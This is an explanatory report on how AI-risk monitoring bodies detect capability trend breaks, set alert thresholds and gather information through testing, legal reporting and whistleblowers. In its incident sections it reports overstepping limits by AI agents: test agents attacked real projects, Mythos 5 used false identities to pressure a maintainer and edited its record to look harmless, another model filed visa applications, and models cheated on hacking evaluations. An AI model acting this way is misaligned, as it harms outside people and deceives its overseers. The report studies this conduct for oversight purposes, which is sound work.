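After estimating a risk, a monitoring body must decide whether to act. It needs to know whether an indicator has really moved, whether the move is large enough to change the best decision, and whether a new measure could still take effect in time. Action may be overdue after a steady rise that everyone expected, yet unnecessary after a dramatic jump in a test score.

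### Whether the indicator has really moved

Most indicators of AI capability keep rising, so analysts have to compare a record score with the trend before treating it as a warning. They plot earlier results by date, on a logarithmic scale if the indicator grows by a steady percentage, and fit a straight line. They can then measure how many months ahead of the line a new result is. If time horizons double every four months and the line predicts 10 hours, a model with a horizon of 20 hours is four months ahead.

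A result above the trend line may be due to chance, or it may be the start of a trend break, a lasting change in the indicator's level or growth rate. After a one-off jump, later models stay about the same number of months ahead of the old trend, but if growth has become faster, the gap keeps widening. The first unusual model looks the same in both cases, so analysts have to wait for later models to see which kind of change it was.

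A body that monitors more indicators is more likely to get a false alarm by chance. If each of 20 independent indicators has a 5% probability of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is 64%.

A running-sum alarm, which statisticians call a CUSUM, picks up a series of small surprises that would each be easy to dismiss. Analysts measure how far each result lies above the trend in standard deviations, a measure of how widely past results scatter around the line. They subtract an allowance for ordinary variation and add the rest to a running total that never falls below zero:

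New total = max(0, old total + distance above trend − allowance)

In this invented example, the allowance is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 4.

| Test | Standard deviations above trend | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

No result is two standard deviations above the trend, so a body that looked at each one separately would probably have ignored all five. If results are independent and normally distributed, these settings produce a false alarm about once in 340 tests. But the alarm takes about eight tests on average to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation, or eight months if the body tests monthly. Lowering the alarm level would give earlier warnings but also more false alarms.

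### How unusual Claude Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compares new models with the trend since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

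Neither range includes zero, so random variation is unlikely to explain either result. A running-sum alarm would have given a less clear result, because it depends on how much earlier models varied around the line. If their standard deviation was two months, Mythos Preview would be 3.5 standard deviations above the line and raise the total from zero to 3.0. GPT-5.5 would then raise it to 4.0 and set off the alarm. If the standard deviation was three months, the total would reach only 2.3 after both models. A body therefore needs a good estimate of the ordinary variation, which is hard to get from little more than a year of models.

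The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview was not a trend break, given its larger size and the time since earlier models. On this view, the break was developers' renewed ability to make models larger. If so, the next jump depends on whether they can keep doing it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US think tank IAPS, notes an earlier jump in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. Two jumps within a few months are a good reason to re-estimate the trend rather than dismiss Mythos Preview as an exception.

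Some of the disagreement about the model came from how evaluators tested it. According to Epoch AI, some had used an early internal version, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to selected organisations was much stronger. Several common benchmarks were also too easy to show the difference, but it was visible on newer ones such as ExploitGym, where models try to exploit 898 real flaws in browsers, operating systems and other programs.

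It is unclear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Compared with the 2025 level, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100m of free use of its models to help organisations find flaws. May's figure is 3.6 times the 2025 level, so if spending on the search rose more than 3.6-fold, they found fewer flaws per dollar than before.

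The most direct comparison comes from curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and it had been checked unusually well. Companies with access to the model were more impressed, though they were not neutral, because they had received free use of it. One of them, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model as good as elite security researchers. A monitoring body could settle whether the new model is better by giving old and new models the same code and the same budget.

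### Whether the change matters

A change matters to a decision if it makes a different measure the best choice. The cost-loss rule, which forecasters also use for weather warnings, gives the probability at which a measure becomes worthwhile. Let p be the probability that an attack happens, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of the measure and r the share of the loss that the measure prevents. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the body pays C and still expects to lose p(1 − r)L. It should therefore act if:

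C + p(1 − r)L < pL

This simplifies to:

p > C / (rL)

Suppose a measure costs $2bn and would prevent half of the $100bn loss from an attack. It is worth taking if the probability of the attack is above 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%. If AI doubles the probability from 1% to 2%, the measure is still not worthwhile. A rise from 3.5% to 4.5% is much smaller in relative terms but changes the decision.

The probability and the cost have to cover the same period. If the $2bn pays for five years of protection and the attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of it happening within the five years is about 4.9%. That is above 4%, so the measure is worthwhile.

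Adopting one measure also affects how much loss the others can prevent. A second measure that costs $15bn and prevents 75% of the loss is worth taking on its own if the probability of the loss exceeds 20%. If the first measure has already halved the loss, the second can prevent only $37.5bn, and the probability has to exceed 40%. A body should therefore recalculate the remaining thresholds each time it adopts a measure.

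The rule treats a loss of $100bn as 100 times as bad as a loss of $1bn. A government that could not recover from the larger loss has good reason to act at a lower probability than the rule implies.

The clearest evidence about Mythos Preview concerned exploit writing, the skill most relevant to patching. Epoch AI concludes that if such capabilities became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. A body deciding whether to speed up patching could therefore act on that evidence without knowing how good the model was at finding flaws.

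### What false alarms do to the decision

The probability in the cost-loss rule has to take account of how often the alarm is wrong. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of happening. An indicator gives an alarm in 90% of the cases in which an attack is coming and in 10% of the cases in which it is not. By Bayes' rule:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 15.5%

The $2bn measure is worthwhile even though more than five out of six alarms are false. An unnecessary measure wastes $2bn, whereas failing to act before an attack forgoes a net benefit of $48bn. The measure therefore breaks even if 4% of alarms are real, or one in 25, and the actual share is well above that, at 15.5%.

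If the probability of the attack were only 0.2% at the outset, the same alarm would raise it to 1.8%, which is too low to justify the measure. A second alarm from an independent indicator of the same quality would raise it to 14%. But two tests that use the same tasks or the same software around the model are likely to be wrong together, so the second alarm would raise the probability by much less.

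False alarms also make a measure less effective if people stop responding to them. If companies follow the rules so carelessly that the measure prevents only a quarter of the loss, it is worthwhile only when the probability of that loss is above 8%.

### How early the alert has to come

A measure that is worth its cost can still come too late. Suppose an indicator grows exponentially and passes the alert threshold just after a test. The body won't find out until the next test, and then needs time to put the measure in place. During the whole delay, the indicator grows by a factor of:

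2^((response time + interval between tests) / doubling time)

To keep the indicator from passing the danger level before the measure works, the body has to divide by that factor:

Alert threshold = danger level / 2^((response time + interval between tests) / doubling time)

If a response takes 12 months and tests run every three months, a capability can grow for up to 15 months between crossing the alert threshold and the response being in place. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is about 4.2 doublings, which puts the alert threshold at about one-eighteenth of the danger level. With a doubling time of seven months, the threshold is about a quarter of the danger level.

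*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a doubling time of roughly seven months for time horizons since 2019, while METR's estimate in November 2026 was 3.6 months. Suppose a body considers a horizon of 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, dangerous and needs about 15 months to prepare for it. It could wait until models reached 113 hours if the older rate held, but would have to act at 28 hours under the newer one. Public models had reached up to 27 hours by then.

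The table shows how many times below the danger level the alert threshold lies.

| Response time | Interval between tests | Doubling time of 3.6 months | Doubling time of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 18 | 4.4 |
| 12 months | 1 month | 12 | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 6 months | 1 month | 3.8 | 2.0 |

Responding faster helps more than testing more often, because most of the delay comes after the test. A body that drafts rules and arranges funding in advance can set its alert much closer to the danger level, where there is less doubt about the threat.

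The formula assumes smooth growth, but capability can jump when a new model appears. A body would need to add seven months to the delay to allow for a seven-month jump like the one Epoch AI found in hacking. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the alert threshold would then be 1/69 of the danger level. Models could do almost nothing dangerous at that point, so few governments would act on the alert. If a measure takes a year, it may be more realistic to start it without waiting for any alert.

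### Automated AI research as an early sign of faster progress

The doubling time can change. If it fell from 3.6 months to 1.8 just after the body set its threshold, the indicator would grow 322-fold during the 15-month delay instead of 18-fold. The change would be hard to see at first, because after three months a model's time horizon would be only about 1.8 times what the old trend predicted, well within the uncertainty of a single measurement.

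The most likely cause of such a change is AI that speeds up AI research, because each improved model could then help build the next one sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes how much AI accelerates AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains. It suggests that planners who assume slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research or can complete several-week software projects without help.

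The share of research that AI does can rise much faster than the speed of research. If programming takes up 40% of a research project's time and AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the project still takes 64% of the original time (60% for everything else and 4% for programming), so it goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Developers may also need more automation just to keep up the old pace, if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

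Evidence from Google in 2026 is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating parts of it with humans still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

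A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements can be true if AI is replacing other sources of progress without yet raising the overall rate. The October finding is stronger evidence because it rests on a measured rate rather than an interview remark, but it covers only one company.

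METR's shorter doubling time is evidence on the other side, since progress on software tasks has clearly sped up. But developers have also spent more on computation and trained their models intensively on programming, so the doubling time alone cannot show how much of the gain came from AI doing research.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses two thresholds for this risk. A model passes the lower one when developers have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond the historical rate. It passes the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. The lower threshold describes a result, so the doubling time will already have changed by the time anyone can confirm that a model has passed it. A monitoring body also needs earlier signs, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes without correction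 and the time that researchers spend checking its work.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The danger level can be defined by what a model can do or by how much harm it is likely to cause. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call these capability thresholds and risk thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Other industries often use risk thresholds. In US aviation, for instance, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

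Risk thresholds address what the public cares about, and they let a government compare AI with other dangers. They also let developers adopt better safeguards, since any measure that keeps the risk below the limit is allowed. Their weakness is that AI risk is harder to measure than capability, and estimates of it are too uncertain. The 90% range in Righetti's model of bioterrorism with AI runs from 0.15% to 13% a year, so it cannot establish whether the risk is above or below a limit of 1%. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

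Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and having companies base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Forecasts collected by Parry and colleagues show how this could work. The median estimate of the yearly risk of a major outbreak was 0.7% if a quarter of novices with AI succeeded in the laboratory, and 1.3% if half did. A government that would accept a yearly risk of no more than 1%, which is halfway between those estimates, could therefore set its capability threshold halfway between the two success rates, at about 38%. It would have to revise that threshold when safeguards or the forecasts changed.

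Most AI companies' safety frameworks use capability thresholds. Jackson and colleagues compare the hacking thresholds as of January 2026. The table gives simplified versions of four of them.

| Company | What a model must do to cross the threshold | What the company could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | The threshold gives no figure |
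| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Success of people with that level of skill |
| Magic | Make it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure | Cost of an attack |
| Meta | Automatically find and exploit flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find | Time experts would need |

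Google also sets alert thresholds below its capability thresholds. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the framework, it planned to test models often enough to be warned before they reached a dangerous level. In the 2026 version, reaching an alert threshold is meant to indicate that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. The time between full assessments corresponds to the interval between tests in the lead-time formula. Google says it may test more often or change the alert threshold if models improve too quickly for its safety margin.

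After an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and prepares a response. If the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold. This is reasonable after a false alarm, but it also lets the company postpone a burdensome response. The framework does not specify the size of the margin between the alert threshold and the dangerous level. An outsider who knew the margin, the response time and the doubling time could check whether the alert came early enough.

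The April 2026 version added "tracked capability levels", which mark significant harm that falls short of severe. They have a different purpose from alert thresholds, because this lesser harm warrants safeguards even if the model never becomes more capable. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the addition an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

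Jackson and colleagues object to basing thresholds on capability alone, because the same capability can be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another. For instance, a model that writes exploits quickly is far more dangerous to a hospital that patches its software slowly than to one that patches promptly. They also criticise thresholds that use words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which a company can interpret as it likes, and thresholds that treat a model as safe until it crosses them.

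As with uplift trials, comparing each model only with those already available can miss a danger that builds up over many releases. Google's misuse thresholds avoid this by comparing the model with a world without generative AI. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. This fairly describes what one release adds, but if every company reasons this way, they will all end up accepting as much risk as the least careful one does.

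The criticism that companies consider only capability is therefore too broad. Once a model crosses a threshold, Google also looks at how well the model's safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and how often people have attempted similar misuse. But Google doesn't have to consider these factors for a model below the threshold, even if defences elsewhere get worse. It also doesn't define the acceptable level of risk.

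Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found the same gap across the industry. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies may do more in practice, but the scores measure written commitments, which are all a regulator can hold them to. A framework that combined the best practices already in use would have scored 54%, so companies could improve considerably without inventing new practices.

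### How much evidence to require before acting

People who want governments to act early argue that acting too late is a worse mistake than acting too soon. If a dangerous capability arrives before the defences, the harm may be irreversible, whereas expertise and testing facilities remain useful even if progress is slow. IAPS makes a similar case about Mythos Preview and urges policymakers to treat AI hacking as a national security risk that requires urgent action.

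The opposing argument is that acting early has costs that are hard to see. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists compliance costs that favour large companies, barriers to open models, limits on AI tools that defenders need, and research that nobody carries out. It also warns that a small chance of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending if nobody counts these costs. In the cost-loss rule, leaving them out makes C too small and the probability threshold too low.

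Sceptics also point to warnings that did not come true. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and no catastrophe occurred in the weeks between its release and Epoch AI's analysis. This is weak evidence of safety, because even with a 10% annual risk of catastrophe, there would be a 98% chance of two months without one.

Much of the dispute depends on whether a government can reverse the measure. Suppose the $2bn measure is now a yearly cost that the government can stop at any time. It still prevents half of a $100bn loss. There is an even chance that the risk is 8% a year or 1% a year, and a three-month study would reveal which. The expected net benefit over the first year depends on what the government does:

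| Decision | Expected net benefit in the first year |
|---|---|
| Act now and keep the measure whatever the study finds | $0.25bn |
| Wait for the study and act only if the risk is 8% | $0.75bn |
| Act now and stop the measure if the risk is 1% | $0.81bn |

The government should act now and continue the study if it can easily stop the measure, but wait if it probably could not repeal it. Supporters of early action tend to assume that governments will correct their mistakes, while opponents expect temporary rules to become permanent. The particular legislature's record is more useful for settling this than another test of an AI model. The case for waiting is also weaker if the study takes longer or the risk is rising quickly.

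Researchers also disagree about whether governments should commit themselves in advance. Koessler and colleagues argue that a predefined limit on risk makes it harder to rationalise a danger after it appears. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* is cautious about automatic "trip wires" because AI has repeatedly passed milestones that once seemed remarkable, such as professional examinations, without any dramatic change in policy. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

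This is a good argument against letting a test score automatically trigger an expensive measure, but a much weaker one against an automatic review, which wastes little if the alarm is false. For security risks, the same RAND analysis favours planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared would be far worse than building model-testing capacity too early.

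## Where a monitoring body gets its information

An alert threshold is useful only if the monitoring body learns in time that an indicator has crossed it, and other people usually know first. AI companies work with their strongest models before outsiders see them. Attackers hide what they do. Hospitals, banks and power companies know how many of their computers are unpatched and how many break-ins they have stopped, but they have reasons not to disclose this. A monitoring body therefore needs several channels of information, and it has to know how quickly information arrives through each one and who can withhold it.

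### Public data

Companies and researchers cannot withhold information they have already published. The idea of permanent government monitoring goes back to a 2021 proposal by Whittlestone and Clark, which relied mainly on such information. They wanted governments to count papers in each field of AI research, follow results on well-known tests, and track the computation, data and money that go into new systems. A jump in research on automated hacking, for example, might prompt a government to spend more on defending against it. They also proposed national records of harm from AI and figures on how much each industry spends on AI.

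The proposal deliberately limited officials to analysing products as an ordinary customer could, without access to companies' internal information. This made sense for technologies that had spent a decade in public research, but it would not have revealed the cryptographic weaknesses that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 while testing unreleased models.

Parts of the proposal now exist. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government says its testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, aims to ensure that AI progress does not catch the country off guard. By December 2025, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. It has also studied 177,000 AI agent tools to see what people use agents for, which is close to what Whittlestone and Clark proposed. The OECD's incident monitor supplies some of the records of harm. Governments have gone further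 than the proposal by testing models before release. But two of the main continuous measures of capability come from private organisations, METR and Epoch AI, so governments depend on those organisations to continue them.

A monitoring body can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer, because anyone can download them. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of one such model, Kimi K3, and found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed US models. However, attackers can already use an open-weight model by the time a monitoring body can download and test it.

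### Testing before release

The most direct evidence about a new model comes from testing it before release with its safeguards switched off. The UK institute has collaboration agreements with several companies, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but companies decide whether to give it access to their models.

Access is voluntary in the United States as well. In 2023, President Biden ordered companies to share their safety test results, but President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which lets companies submit their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before release. A month may be enough to fix flaws that a model finds in a few important programs, but it is too short for measures that take a year.

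A company can refuse to give a monitoring body access, and its government can ask it to refuse. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until US officials had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. The two companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). On 12 October, The Straits Times reported, citing the Telegraph, that the US government had reversed the request (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

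The reversal restored access but did not guarantee it. A body outside the United States that relies on American companies' goodwill should plan for losing access at short notice, for instance by agreeing with partner governments to exchange results. Negotiating access also takes time. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, which had come out in April.

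### The testing incident of July 2026

Testing can also cause harm. On 4 August 2026, the UK institute disclosed that AI agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff were comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. Staff had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access to download tools.

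In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

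Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares are a poor estimate of how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules.

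The activity began on 25 July. The institute noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the agents had already been active for up to three days because no system was monitoring the test as it ran.

The institute then paused its highest-risk hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it could resume most testing after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. The pause lasted about two months and overlapped with the White House request.

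An interruption like this reduces the warning time. With a 12-month response, tests every three months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, a two-month pause would mean lowering the alert threshold from about 1/18 of the danger level to about 1/26. A monitoring body can reduce this problem by having a second organisation ready to run the same tests.

The new controls may also affect the results. An agent may score lower without open internet access, so the institute will need to test some models with and without it before comparing new scores with old ones. The incident led to a new indicator, which is how often models carry out unsanctioned attacks on software projects in simulations. In September, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

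### Reports that the law requires

Laws can oblige companies to report what they might otherwise keep to themselves. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Law | Status | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services |
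| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | European Commission's AI Office |

SB 53 also covers unreleased models. The largest developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries are one of the few legal channels that can give warning before a release. But the companies carry out the assessments themselves, and the law does not give the state office that receives the summaries any power to test the models.

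The EU's rules go further. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the criterion for "systemic risk", which normally means training with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can therefore learn of a powerful model while it is still being trained. Since August 2026, it has also been able to demand documents and evaluate models itself, access that neither of the two state laws gives officials.

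The definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline for reporting it. SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so the law would probably not cover an agent that deceives strangers and tries to plant malicious code but hurts nobody. A monitoring body needs to hear about such near misses because they are more common than disasters and come earlier.

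### Incident reports

A near miss of this kind led to a wider federal demand for incident reports. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October about a model that had submitted 20 visa applications during testing, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The next day, the White House's AI task force declared that all AI companies must report and remedy security incidents involving their models. Its statement included no penalty or means of enforcement, so a company that doesn't report an incident risks little more than government disapproval.

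The State Department heard about the May application more than four months after it happened. The company may have been slow to notice it or slow to report it, and these problems need different remedies. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not make discovery faster. A monitoring body should therefore ask when the incident began, when the company discovered it and when the company told the government. The UK institute's incident began on 25 July, was discovered on 28 July and was made public on 4 August.

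Operators of essential services have fewer duties to report AI-enabled attacks. Trump's June order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cyber agency CISA to form a voluntary clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software vulnerabilities (CGTN, 2026). The White House launched it in July (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In November, the AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026).

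Two obstacles could reduce the flow of reports. The first is that the 2015 law behind US cyber information-sharing expires in December 2026 unless Congress renews it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). The law protects companies from lawsuits over the threat information they share. Without it, their lawyers may advise them to share less, and the number of reports could fall while attacks rise. The second is that CISA, which normally works with these operators, was missing from the task force's work in October, according to Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

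If a monitoring body asked operators to report only AI-powered attacks, it would miss many of them, because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. Operators could instead report every serious attack, with details such as how fast the intruder moved, and the body could judge what role AI played.

A body that receives reports from two separate sources can estimate how many attacks neither of them saw:

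Estimated total = attacks in list A × attacks in list B / attacks in both lists

A monitoring body can estimate how many attacks go unreported by comparing reports from two sources. Suppose AI companies report 60 attacks, operators report 40, and 12 appear in both lists. Operators therefore reported 20% of the 60 attacks the companies reported. If they also reported 20% of all attacks, their 40 reports imply a total of 200. The two lists together contain only 88 different attacks, so 112 would have gone unreported. If attacks by clumsy attackers are more likely to appear in both lists, the true total is higher. The method also requires both sources to identify the victims, at least to the monitoring body.

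### What staff know

The people who build a model may notice a dangerous ability long before any formal report. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) examines three hypothetical emergencies in the United States. In the first, a company loses control of an AI that is speeding up AI research. In the second, a foreign state steals a powerful model. In the third, a company publishes an open-weight model, and users find a cheap way to bypass its safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

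Company staff are among the first to see the warning signs in the loss-of-control and biological scenarios. Biden's order, then in force, would have required the company to share the results of formal safety tests. But if an engineer had noticed a dangerous capability during development, outside such a test, neither the engineer nor the company would have had to tell the government. The worried employees in the loss-of-control scenario don't know whom to contact.

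Wasil and colleagues wrote the scenarios, so the scenarios are not evidence of how often staff would actually be first. The assumption is plausible, though, because staff work with the model every day. The visa applications are also consistent with it, because the State Department heard about them from the company.

Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading developers. Officials would ask which capabilities worry them most and how much AI is speeding up their own research. The interviews would cost little and could reveal a change months before a release, but they would be less reliable if managers chose who spoke or employees feared for their jobs. Wasil and colleagues also propose a hotline with specially trained staff, and inspectors who work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear plants.

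The paper quotes former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking out. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. SB 53 closes part of this gap by protecting employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. But it covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing such risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed the danger might not qualify.

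A warning can also get lost inside the government. The official who receives it may not know where to send it, or a senior colleague may not see why an AI that is good at AI research is a security matter. A hotline therefore needs a written procedure for passing warnings on, and drills to check that people follow it.

### Intelligence

Intelligence services look for people who would never report themselves. In the theft scenario, they might intercept messages showing that a foreign state knows about the model and plans to steal it. Companies' misuse reports, which cover only their own models, cannot provide this kind of warning.

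Intelligence is better suited to finding large AI projects than to finding the people who use AI. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres. Few researchers can advance the field, so efforts to recruit them might reveal a secret project. Smuggled chips are harder to track because they leave few formal records. A small group running a stolen or open-weight model would be even harder to find.

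The intelligence services decide who sees their information. A civilian regulator without security-cleared staff may be told that a threat has grown but not why, in which case it cannot check the conclusion or combine it with other evidence.

### Independence, secrecy and cost

The AI Security Institute says an advantage of state-backed testing is that its staff can use national security information in their evaluations. But testers who need a company's permission have a reason not to offend it. The institute has still published unwelcome results, including cheating by models in all its hacking evaluations. This suggests that depending on companies for access has not silenced it, though a legal right to access would be a stronger guarantee that it can report freely.

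Secrecy makes independence harder to judge. The US framework for reviewing new models is confidential, and in September 2026 ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. A government has good reason to hide the details of a working attack, but much less reason to hide which kinds of model it reviews, what it tests them for and who receives the results. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether a lack of warnings means the models are safe or nobody checked them for dangers.

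The UK institute warns that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). One long attack on the institute's simulated company network cost about $85 with a leading closed model. At that price, the roughly 300 failed attempts needed to rule out a success rate above 1% would cost about $25,500. Using ten times the computation per attempt would raise the cost to about $255,000 for one model on one network, excluding the wages of the people who read the records. The institute has released software that saves money by stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough.

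Companies and their supporters object that oversight slows innovation. Trump postponed signing an earlier version of the June order over concerns that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday (2026). This is a weak argument against reporting duties like those in SB 53, which mostly require summaries of work that a careful company does anyway, but a stronger one against a long review that delays every release.

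Companies also worry that a report will be used against them. The task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent. Limiting liability would probably produce more reports, but full immunity would weaken the incentive to prevent incidents. A compromise is to bar regulators from using the report itself as evidence, while leaving the company liable for any harm they can prove with other evidence.

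### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence.") Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

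Auditors with continuing access could notice problems in the months between government testing, which usually happens shortly before a model's release, and incident reports, which arrive after something has gone wrong. The timetable is awkward, however, because the auditors are due a month before the standards. An audit of internal controls also shows only whether a company follows its procedures, not how dangerous its models are.

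AI companies hire their own auditors, who may hesitate to criticise a client. A monitoring body could reduce this problem by approving the auditors, limiting how long each one serves the same company and requiring them to report dangerous capabilities directly to the government. If auditors report only to the company, officials may not learn of these capabilities until the model is ready for release.

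## What happens when a threshold is crossed

An indicator is little use if nobody knows what to do when it crosses a threshold. Officials would then have to choose a response and find the legal authority and money for it while the danger grew. The Federation of American Scientists warned of this failure, which it called "dashboard theater".

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises about a robot insurgency. The participants' top priorities were a detailed response plan written before the crisis, rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, and more resilient infrastructure.

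Few governments have prepared in this way. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how AI is deployed, or for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It used public information, so it may have missed secret plans.

### A table that links indicators to responses

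In 2024, the US telecommunications agency NTIA published an example of a planned response in a report on open-weight models. NTIA's *Appendix* considers the risk that general-purpose AI models enable more people in the United States to make and use a weapon. The two indicators are how much training a person needs to make the weapon with AI's help and how easily that person can get the materials. A single new model can change both, because it may also find a way to use materials that are easier to buy.

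The two indicators together select a cell, which lists the measures to consider:

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
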